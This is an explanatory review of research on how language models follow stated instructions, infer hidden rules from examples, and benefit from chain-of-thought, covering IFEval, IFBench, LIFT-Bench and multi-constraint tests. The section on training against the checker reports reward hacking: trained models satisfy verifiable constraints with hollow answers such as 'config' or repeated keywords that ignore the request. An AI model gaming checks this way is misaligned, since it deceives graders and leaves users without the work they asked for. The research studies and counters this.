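# How well language models follow instructions and infer rules from few examples, and whether chain-of-thought helps

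## Instructions, hidden rules and chains of thought

A large language model is a computer program that answers a written request, the prompt, by producing text one small piece (a token) at a time. Its output depends on the prompt and on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training. People tell a model what to do mainly by stating a rule or by showing a few worked examples and leaving the rule unstated. Models sometimes fail to follow the stated rule or to infer the unstated one. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether it helps to have the model write out some reasoning before it answers. This raises scores a great deal on some tasks, but on others it has no effect or lowers them.

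### One task in two versions

For example, the rule "write the list backwards and leave out every number above 50" turns the list 12, 70, 8, 31 into 31, 8, 12.

In one version of the task, the prompt states the rule in those words. This tests *instruction following*, which means producing output that meets every requirement in the prompt. A *constraint* is a requirement that someone can check separately from the rest. The example has two constraints, the order and the cut-off. A model that answers 31, 8, 70, 12 gets the order right but breaks the cut-off.

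The other version leaves the sentence out and shows two worked cases instead: [5, 90, 14] becomes [14, 5], and [62, 3, 40, 77] becomes [40, 3]. Each input-output pair is a *demonstration*, and the rule behind the pairs, which nobody tells the model, is the *hidden rule*. The model must infer the rule from the demonstrations (*rule induction*) and apply it to the new list (*rule execution*), and it can succeed at one and fail at the other. Researchers call it *in-context learning* when a model picks up a task from demonstrations in the prompt, with no change to its weights. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the set-up formally: every demonstration (x, y) satisfies y = f(x) for one fixed rule f, and the model must produce f(x) for a new x without seeing f.

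The two demonstrations above also fit the rule "sort from largest to smallest and leave out every number above 50". A model that infers this rule will answer 31, 12, 8, and a marker will count that as a failure even though it fits both demonstrations. A third demonstration, in which 20, 9, 33 becomes 33, 9, 20, would rule out sorting. The cut-off would still be uncertain, since any value from 40 to 61 would explain which numbers were kept.

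### Why a few examples do not fix a rule

Any finite set of examples fits many rules. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Its best-known illustration in psychology is the triple 2, 4, 6, from an experiment Peter Wason published in 1960. If the numbers run from 1 to 100, one can count how many triples each candidate rule allows.

| Rule that fits 2, 4, 6 | Triples it allows | Advantage over "any rising numbers" if the triple is a random draw |
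|---|---|---|
| A number, its double, its triple | 33 | 4,900 to 1 |
| Even numbers rising by two | 48 | 3,369 to 1 |
| Any numbers rising by two | 96 | 1,684 to 1 |
| Numbers rising in equal steps | 2,450 | 66 to 1 |
| Rising even numbers | 19,600 | 8 to 1 |
| Any rising numbers | 161,700 | 1 to 1 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence. The odds between two rules after seeing an example equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times more probable the example is under one rule than under the other. Suppose someone drew the triple 2, 4, 6 at random from all those that the true rule allows. The chance of drawing it is 1 in 48 under "even numbers rising by two" and 1 in 161,700 under "any rising numbers". The example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by 161,700 / 48, or about 3,369. A person who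 first thought the broad rule a hundred times likelier should now favour the narrow one by about 34 to 1.

This preference for rules that allow fewer cases is called the *size principle*, and it comes from the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum's Bayesian account of learning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020) explains that the principle assumes strong sampling, meaning that the examples are random draws from the true concept. More random draws quickly show which rule is right. If the true rule is "any rising numbers", a second random triple has only a 0.03% chance of also fitting "even numbers rising by two". If the second triple does fit, the odds for the narrow rule rise to about 11 million to 1.

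This argument assumes that the triple was drawn at random. If someone instead chose 2, 4, 6 because it suggests a narrower rule than the true one, the size of the rule does not affect which triple appears. The factor of 3,369 then falls to 1, and the solver has only prior beliefs for choosing between the candidates. A solver who knew that the example was chosen to mislead would have reason to favour the broad rule.

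Test designers sometimes choose misleading examples on purpose. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), by Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, a model plays a game in which it must find a hidden category, and the three opening items come from a narrower category than the answer. If the answer is "animal", for instance, all three may be vertebrates. "Vertebrates" is then a sensible first guess, and the model can try further items before committing to an answer. A test that shows a few examples once and then marks the answer doesn't allow this, so some of the failures it records may be reasonable guesses, though not those that contradict one of the examples.

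It is less certain that people reason by the size principle than that its arithmetic is right. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found support for it across a varied set of human data. Much of the other evidence comes from the number game, in which people see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) reports that after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rate powers of two as almost certain to belong, 24 as possible and 23 as very unlikely.

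Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave 255 such sets to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and compared its answers and people's with those of a Bayesian model. On a scale where 0 means identical, people's answers were 0.36 from the Bayesian model's and o1-mini's were 0.56. The size principle did not improve the match with people, whose distance fell slightly, to 0.33, when the researchers replaced it with a check of only whether the examples fit the rule. The variant closest to o1-mini (0.42) ignored prior beliefs and picked whichever rule made the examples most probable. Given only the number 15, that rule is "15 and nothing else", and o1-mini did tend to accept only the number shown, while people also accepted multiples of five and nearby numbers. The result is evidence that a model's guesses can follow a different logic from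 a person's, but it is weaker evidence about current systems, because the prompt encouraged bare yes-or-no replies and o1-mini is now an old model.

### From a style of prompt to a kind of model

*Chain-of-thought*, or CoT, is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Direct answering* means giving the answer without writing any reasoning first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term chain-of-thought prompting. Its best-known example is a word problem about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. A demonstration in an ordinary prompt gives the question and "The answer is 11". A chain-of-thought demonstration also shows that 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Eight such demonstrations more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K,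 a set of school word problems.

The gain appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary prompts. On the easiest one-step problems, the gain was tiny or negative. Wei and colleagues also tested two variations. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra tokens with no content. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Neither did much better than an ordinary prompt, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered and that they had to come before the answer.

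Later that year another group found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt, with no worked reasoning in the demonstrations, could bring part of the benefit. "A CoT prompt" may therefore mean a generic phrase or a hand-written procedure, and accuracy can differ greatly between the two. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, asked GPT-4 to plan how to stack blocks that all started on a table. It solved 3.8% of the problems without a CoT prompt, 5.0% with the generic phrase, and 59.3% when the prompt demonstrated a procedure for that specific kind of problem. Even with that procedure, accuracy fell as the stacks grew taller than those in the demonstrations.

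OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained to use a chain of thought rather than relying on a prompt to elicit one. The company trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for outputs that score well. A model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering is called a *reasoning model*. Users often cannot read the chain. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company bills for the reasoning tokens but shows at most a summary of them.

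Some later models have a *thinking mode*, a switch that turns the model's written reasoning on or off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) calls this hybrid thinking, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models are the usual research example. Many newer models have a *reasoning effort* setting, either alongside the switch or instead of it. Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max".

### What researchers believed in 2024

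By 2024 many people in the field expected chain-of-thought prompting to help on nearly any reasoning task. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested that belief in *To CoT or not to CoT?* by reviewing the literature and running new experiments. They screened 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answering, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. On average, chain-of-thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without it.

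Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. To find out why, they split problems into planning (turning the question into a small program or a set of logical formulas) and execution (working through that plan to an answer). Most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing rather than from having one, and running the plan through a Python interpreter or a theorem prover usually worked better still. On this evidence, chain-of-thought is mainly a rather error-prone way of keeping track of steps.

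The averages do not adjust for the extra computation that chain-of-thought uses, which could be done, for instance, by letting the direct method combine several attempts. Chain-of-thought also sometimes helped outside mathematics and logic. About a third of the comparisons on commonsense, knowledge and "soft reasoning" datasets showed a statistically significant benefit, though nearly half of those significant results were on MMLU and its harder successor, where most of the benefit came from mathematics questions.

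The study is weaker evidence about instruction following and rule induction than people sometimes assume. Its survey grouped inductive reasoning with deduction and analogy, so the 6.9 points for "logic" do not measure rule induction. None of the five categories in its own tests covered obeying constraints. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) had already found no overall gain from CoT prompts on pattern tasks with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model, although GPT-3.5 did improve on some of the datasets.

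### Three comparisons that people run together

The sentence "reasoning helps" can rest on three quite different experiments.

Sprague and colleagues gave the same model two prompts, one asking for reasoning and one asking for an immediate answer. Zheng and colleagues did the same, with identical demonstrations under both prompts. The weights do not change, so a difference in score comes from the prompt and what the model writes in response. This design alone cannot separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of the extra tokens, which is why the dots in the 2022 experiment were a useful control. It also depends on the model following the prompt, and Sprague and colleagues checked that the answer did come early in the output under the direct prompt.

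That check often fails with reasoning models. Zheng and colleagues left o1 and DeepSeek-R1 out of their main test because neither supports direct answering. The problem persists. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* reports that the request "Answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

Comparing **one set of weights with thinking on and off** is the relevant test for a user choosing a setting, but it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning, because a model can still reason in its visible answer with thinking off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. It scored 63% with thinking on, averaging about 11,400 tokens per answer, and 24% with thinking off, averaging about 4,000. A second model, used as a judge, found reasoning in the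 visible text of 92 to 100% of "off" answers across three sizes of Qwen3 and three benchmarks. The prompt may explain some of this, since the paper's sample question begins by asking the model to reason step by step. But it can't explain all of it. Wang and colleagues also trained models from one common base and tested them on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model trained on both modes scored 77% with thinking off, using about 3,000 tokens per answer, while a model trained only on direct answers scored 53%, using 430.

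The two modes are also similar inside the model. In Qwen3 they share all their weights and differ by a few tokens that the software adds to the prompt. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B further with thinking off. Its AIME score in that mode rose from 17% to 43%, while its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. A small part of the model's internal activity separates the two modes, and when the researchers reset that part to its values before this training, 75% of the gain disappeared. The gain came largely from the thinking mode returning rather than from better direct answering. Comparing thinking on with thinking off therefore compares more reasoning with less, and on mathematics it probably understates the difference between reasoning and not reasoning at all.

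Developers can no longer turn off thinking in several recent models. According to Anthropic, it cannot be disabled in Claude Opus 5.5 and is always on in Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no "none" setting for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have one. Google Cloud says thinking cannot be disabled in Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro either. Researchers can still compare low effort with high, but a difference in score may have causes other than the length of the reasoning. In Claude models, the effort setting affects every output token, including the visible answer and tool calls, and the model decides for each request whether to think at all.

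The last kind of comparison is between **two different models**, one a reasoning model and one not. It shows which model to use for a job, but it is weak evidence about why that model does better, because models from different companies differ in size, training data and much else. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reduces these differences by including pairs that share a base model, such as the "think" and "instruct" versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. The models in such a pair still differ in their later training, and the non-reasoning models were tested with randomness turned off, while the reasoning models kept their default settings.

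*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) proposes a more closely matched comparison, which would run the base, instruction-tuned and thinking versions of one model family through the same software. It also raises the possibility that written reasoning might help a model name the hidden rule more often and from fewer examples, but also make it more confident in its guess than the examples warrant. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would miss this overconfidence.

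## Instructions a program can check: IFEval and IFBench

The best-known tests of instruction following use *verifiable constraints*, which a short program can mark as met or broken. A program can check "Use no commas" by searching the answer for a comma, but it can't check "Write in a funny tone" this way because people disagree about what is funny. A program can mark thousands of answers at almost no cost and always gives the same answer the same mark, and developers can use these marks as a reward in training. However, an answer can meet every constraint and still be useless to the person who asked.

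### IFEval and its four scores

Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), and it became the standard test of instructions a program can check. They wanted to avoid human marking, which is slow and hard to reproduce, and marking by another language model, which can be wrong. IFEval has 25 types of constraint, on matters such as length, keywords, capital letters, punctuation and format. Each of its 541 prompts includes one to three of these. In one prompt, the model must use fewer than 487 words to say who built the first artificial ice rink.

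Adding constraints at random produces some prompts that make no sense, such as a request for five paragraphs in under 20 words. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to find and remove these. They then had a model reword the rest, so that scores wouldn't depend on how well a model handles one phrasing. Finally, they checked every prompt by hand.

IFEval gives four scores, one for each combination of two ways to count and two ways to check. *Prompt-level accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. *Instruction-level accuracy* is the share of individual constraints met across all prompts, so an answer that meets two out of three earns partial credit. Under *strict* scoring, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Under *loose* scoring, it also checks seven edited copies, which leave out the first line, the last line, the asterisks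 that mark bold or italic text, or some combination of these, and it counts a constraint as met if any of the eight versions passes.

The edits are there to forgive harmless departures. If the prompt says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put the last five words in bold, and the asterisks then defeat an exact search. Suppose a prompt asks for an email inviting a colleague to lunch, with no commas, at least 18 words and that postscript at the very end. The model writes:

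```
Sure, here it is:
Hi Sam. Lunch is on me this Friday at noon.
P.S. **I do like the cake**
```

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | Broken: there is one after "Sure" | Met without the first line |
| At least 18 words | Met: 20 words | Met as written |
| Ends with the postscript | Broken: ends with asterisks | Met without the asterisks |
| Instruction-level accuracy | 33% | 100% |
| Prompt-level accuracy | 0% | 100% |

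Loose scoring is too lenient here, because none of the eight versions meets all three constraints. Deleting the first line removes the comma but leaves only 16 words. The prompt still passes because loose scoring checks each constraint separately and accepts any version that meets it. Zhou and colleagues warned that loose scoring would pass some answers wrongly and meant it to supplement the strict score.

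In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strictest of the four measures (prompt-level, strict) and 85.4% on the most lenient (instruction-level, loose). PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, scored between 43.1% and 59.1%, depending on the measure. Two papers can therefore report "IFEval accuracy" figures many points apart for the same model because they used different measures.

### Old constraints and new ones

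By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion weights. Some developers were also training on IFEval's own constraint types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) cites Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers made training data by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. A high score could therefore mean that a model followed instructions well in general, or only that it had been trained on those 25 types.

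To tell these apart, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types. They took most of the requests from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT. They added one or two constraints to each request, and human annotators checked that the combination made sense. Some constraints are things a user might want, such as a word count within a range or a list in reverse alphabetical order. Others are closer to word games, such as requiring two statements for every question or allowing only words whose length is a prime number.

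GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. Smaller models did much worse, both in the paper's own tests and in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used 108 of the IFEval prompts.

| Model | Tested by | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Pyatkin and colleagues | 81.1% | 25.5% |
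| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Pyatkin and colleagues | 74.7% | 31.3% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | Pyatkin and colleagues | 61.7% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Li and colleagues | 80.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Li and colleagues | 71.2% | 26.5% |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they had learned its particular constraints rather than the general skill. The drop in scores on IFBench can't show this alone, because the researchers deliberately chose hard constraints, which would lower scores even if no model had trained for IFEval. The change in the models' ranking is stronger evidence. Tülu (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) leads Qwen2.5 by 6 points on IFEval and trails it by 6 on IFBench. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama leads Qwen2.5 by 9 points on IFEval and trails it by 4 on IFBench. Gaps this small are uncertain with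 a few hundred prompts at most, but these reversals are what one would expect if part of some models' lead on IFEval came from practice.

A training experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues is better evidence. They trained Tülu on IFEval's constraint types with different numbers. For instance, the test limited responses to a maximum of between 1 and 20 sentences, while the training prompts set the maximum between 20 and 40. The model scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's own range, so it had partly learned particular values. Training on a wider range that included the test's range worked as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better.

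Training on IFEval-style constraints seems to help some models more than others with the new constraints in IFBench. Li and colleagues trained two models on pairs of better and worse answers to IFEval-style prompts. Qwen2.5 gained 19.5 points on IFEval but only 5.5 on IFBench, while Llama gained 7.4 on IFEval and 13.9 on IFBench.

### Training against the checker

Pyatkin and colleagues also used the checking programs for *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the reward for an answer depends on the constraints it meets. They wrote 29 more constraint types for training, combined them with IFEval's 25, and kept IFBench's 58 for testing.

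Tülu's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, so training on some constraints did improve performance on others. On IFBench, accuracy rose much more on word-level constraints, such as the one about prime numbers (from 7% to 48%), than on counting constraints (from 45% to 53%). Training on prompts with several constraints worked better than training on prompts with one, even though IFBench never uses more than two.

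Scores on IFBench have risen a lot since then. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 on its "Medium" setting led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a ranking kept by an independent testing firm, with 83.3%. An earlier Grok model and the Chinese MiniMax-M3 each had 82.9%. These scores are now ambiguous in the same way IFEval's were in 2025, because Pyatkin and colleagues published the 58 constraints and the programs that check them, and a developer could have trained on either.

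### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the task

One of the trained models in that study was given a word problem about how much a flower shop should cut its price to make the most profit. The prompt also required the answer to use the word "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords, highlight at least six sections and run to at least 972 words. The model repeated the five keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers or prices. Repeating them this way supplies the keywords, the highlighting and the length.

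Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises the score that training rewards without doing what the score was supposed to measure. It also lowered Tülu's score on a separate test, AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, but IFBench accuracy was then only 30%, which meant losing about three quarters of the original IFBench gain.

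In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues looked for the same problem in frontier models. They ran the models on IFBench and scored every answer in two ways. The usual programs checked the constraints, measured by prompt-level loose accuracy. Three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well the answer dealt with the request, without seeing the constraint. Models that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings. Every model they compared got high ratings when the prompt contained only the request, so the lower ratings were not because those models were worse at the requests. Adding the constraint lowered ratings most for the models that were best at meeting constraints.

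For example, the judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 9.33 for its answer to one request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check, but the judges gave it 2.00.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Nobody can write a good summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, and the judges are instructed to reward depth, which lowers the ratings of answers that a constraint keeps short. The ratings of frontier models therefore don't show how much better the answers could have been. Yoon and colleagues' training experiment comes closer to showing that. They used five settings: Tülu 3 8B, and two small Qwen3 models, each with thinking on and with thinking off. In each setting, they compared the model before training, after training on the checker's result, and after training with their own correction, CALIF.

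| Average over five settings | Constraint accuracy on IFBench | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.5 |
| Trained on the checker's verdict | 44.9% | 3.0 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.6% | 4.6 |

Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points when an answer had failed the check before training and passed afterwards. It fell by 1.26 points even when the answer had passed both times, so the drop wasn't needed to meet the constraints. One prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model explained the function in three sentences, passed the check and got 7 out of 10 for quality. After training, its whole answer was "config", which passed the check but didn't explain the function.

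Yoon and colleagues trace the failure to a missing term in the reward. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | request, constraint) ∝ P(constraint met | answer, request) × P(answer | request)

The checker stands in for the first factor on the right. The reward omits the second factor, which is how likely the answer would be as a reply to the request alone. "Config" scores very low on that factor. However, simply adding the factor to the reward backfired, because the model learned to write long, repetitive text in which every word is easy to predict.

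CALIF instead gives a small bonus when the answer's likelihood falls between two reference points. The lower one comes from the untrained model's answer to the request with its constraint, and the upper one from its answer to the request alone. An answer above the upper point earns nothing, even if it meets the constraints. This kept quality unchanged, but constraint accuracy rose by under 8 points, compared with 18 for the plain checker. The plain checker's larger gain may not be worth much, because on three other benchmarks, which grade answers against detailed lists of criteria, it improved on the untrained models in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF did so in 40.

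### Putting the task into the score

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) changes the test as well as the reward. Its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, which AI21 Labs released in October 2026, has 784 tasks in which a model must write a document on a given topic. In 604 of them, the prompt includes an outline, and each constraint applies to a single section. For example, in a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, trace the origins of the championships, and discuss their importance. Programs check the first two requirements, and a language model, Gemma-4-31B, judges the other two. The remaining 180 tasks, called "flat", have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole document, as in IFEval.

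For tasks with an outline, following the outline counts for 10% of the score and meeting the other constraints counts for 90%. Goldstein and colleagues write that a document with the right format and no real content would score close to zero. That seems too strong, because the 90% includes constraints that programs check, such as word counts, and a document like that could meet some of them. But it couldn't get full marks the way "config" did.

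They tested 17 models, running each task eight times. These are nine of them:

| Model | Tasks with an outline | Flat tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

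The scores are averages over constraints, with partial credit, so 0.96 doesn't mean 96% of the documents were error-free. Adding constraints to other parts of the document lowered the strongest models' scores only slightly. GPT-5.5 lost about 1.5% of a section's score for each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere, while GPT-5 nano lost 5.5%.

Surprisingly, nearly all the leading models do much worse on the flat tasks, even though these contain far fewer constraints, and GPT-5 nano matches GPT-5.5 on them. When Goldstein and colleagues looked only at tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one model still scored significantly lower without an outline. Satisfying all the constraints across a whole document may be harder than satisfying them section by section. Some of the shortfall may also come from contradictory constraints. The software that generates the tasks doesn't check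 for contradictions, which are more likely when all the constraints apply to the same text.

Goldstein and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on a matching set of tasks, LIFT-Train, and compared it with the same model trained on IFTrain, the data from Pyatkin and colleagues. The model trained on IFTrain showed the same collapse that Yoon and colleagues found. Its typical answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of its answers scored high with fewer than 30 words. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of the Chinese revolution of 1911, with no word used more than four times, and the model answered "China". Training on LIFT-Train produced no high-scoring answers under 30 words, even in a version made up entirely of flat tasks.

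| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Each kind of training mainly raised scores on the test that resembled it. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither, IFTrain slightly lowered scores and LIFT-Train raised them by less than one point. Scoring the content of the answer seems to prevent the one-word replies, but these results give little evidence that it teaches a model to follow other kinds of instructions.

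### What programs cannot check, and what model judges miss

A program can't check much of what people ask for. It can count the sentences in a condolence letter, but it can't check whether the letter is kind, whether a summary keeps the author's meaning, or whether an answer addresses the question. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints in real use are like this, and that their own can look contrived by comparison.

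The usual alternative is to ask another language model to judge the response, as Yoon and colleagues did for quality. Such judges are often too lenient. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 820 texts, 429 of which broke at least one constraint. GPT-4.1 passed 347 of those 429. Many of the texts had the right tone and topic but the wrong number of words, and GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the length instead of counting. Models newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, may do better.

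LIFT-Bench's judge, Gemma-4-31B, is newer but also too lenient. Goldstein and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 305 cases, each about a single constraint. The annotators accepted 227, while the judge accepted 292 when given the full prompt and the full document. Giving it only the relevant passage, as LIFT-Bench does, helped a good deal, but it still accepted 45 of the 78 cases that the annotators had rejected. LIFT-Bench's scores for judged constraints are therefore probably somewhat too high.

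Su and colleagues got much better results by dividing the work between code and a model. In their system, a model splits the instruction into separate constraints and writes a small program for each one that code can check. The model itself judges only tone and topic. With GPT-4.1 in every role, the number of faulty texts that passed fell from 347 to 23. Those 23 passed because GPT-4.1 altered the texts while copying them into the checker, and the altered versions met the constraints. The approach needs a capable model, since with the smaller GPT-4o-mini it did worse than simply asking for a verdict. It is also less well tested on matters of judgement than on counting, because Su and colleagues left out qualities such as clarity and fluency as too subjective to label.

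## Many instructions at once and over long conversations

IFBench's prompts have only one or two constraints, while a real request can have many. Suppose a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is about 60% for ten constraints (0.95^10) and 36% for twenty (0.95^20). To meet all ten 95% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time. A score that counts constraints separately doesn't show this drop, because the model still meets 19 of 20 on average.

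Some constraints are much harder than others, so a model's success at following a whole prompt depends on which ones the prompt combines. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o on single instructions. The model kept to a paragraph count 87% of the time, a character count 81% of the time and a sentence count 73% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 51% chance of getting all three right. Adding a ban on commas would not lower that figure, because GPT-4o obeyed the ban every time.

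### Whether failures are independent

Two studies from August 2026 seem to disagree about whether models' failures on different instructions are independent in practice. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 constraints that a program could check. For each pair of constraints, Vasileva measured how closely failing one was linked to failing the other. The average was 0.07, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The strongest links were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text, such as two that both fail when the number of sentences is wrong.

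Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, found that instructions often interfere with each other. They combined up to 20 instructions, chosen at random from a pool of 22. In one prompt with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini followed the instruction to use JSON, a strict data format, and thereby broke four others, including one to include a section heading.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose their combinations. Vasileva's software discarded combinations that no answer could satisfy, which were about 98% of those it drew at 12 constraints. Anand and Chattaraj kept them because nobody screens real prompts for contradictions. Of their 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 are logically impossible, and a random 20 of the 22 instructions will include about 12 of those 15, so part of the decline they report is unavoidable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed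 96% of instructions when given one and 60% when given twenty, while GPT-5-mini fell from 96% to 20%. They also report that models followed about 12% of the remaining pairs together less often than the separate rates for each instruction predict, though their confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% suggests a somewhat lower figure.

Even if a model's success on each constraint is nearly independent of the others, its chance of meeting all of them falls steeply as constraints are added. In Vasileva's test, the average model met a constraint 71% of the time when it was the only one and 41% of the time when there were eight. Models met all eight in 5.7% of answers. Multiplying 41% by itself eight times would give less than 0.1%. The actual figure is higher presumably because the average mixes weak models with a few strong ones that supply most of the complete successes. GPT-5.5 did best, but it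 still failed more than half of the prompts once they had seven constraints. Twelve of the 15 models failed more than half once there were three or fewer.

These scores depend partly on the models' output limits. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because its reasoning had been using up the space.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, used far more instructions, but much simpler ones. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words taken from company filings. Each word counts as one instruction, and a program searches the report for that exact word. They ran each of 20 models five times at every list length. The scores below are the average share of words included.

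| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98% | 85% | 69% |
| o3, high effort | 100% | 98% | 98% | 63% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 99% | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 95% | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 49% | 22% | 15% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 27% | 9% | 7% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stay almost perfect up to 150 required words or more and then fall quickly, GPT-4.1 declines fairly steadily, and Llama 4 Scout loses most of its accuracy early before levelling off. Even a model with near-perfect accuracy can omit at least one word from many of its reports. At 100 required words, o3 included 98.2% of them, and if its misses were independent, only about 16% of its reports would contain the whole list.

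When the list of words to include was long, most errors were omissions. The other kind of error was using a related form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". With 500 words on the list, Llama 4 Scout left words out 35 times as often as it altered them.

Models also followed instructions near the top of the list more reliably, but only at medium lengths. This bias was usually strongest around 150 to 200 instructions. Beyond 300, most models made at most about one and a half times as many errors in the last third of the list as in the first. In Vasileva's much shorter lists, position made almost no difference.

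IFScale also measures how much a model tends to write. With 500 required words, o3 produced reports of only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

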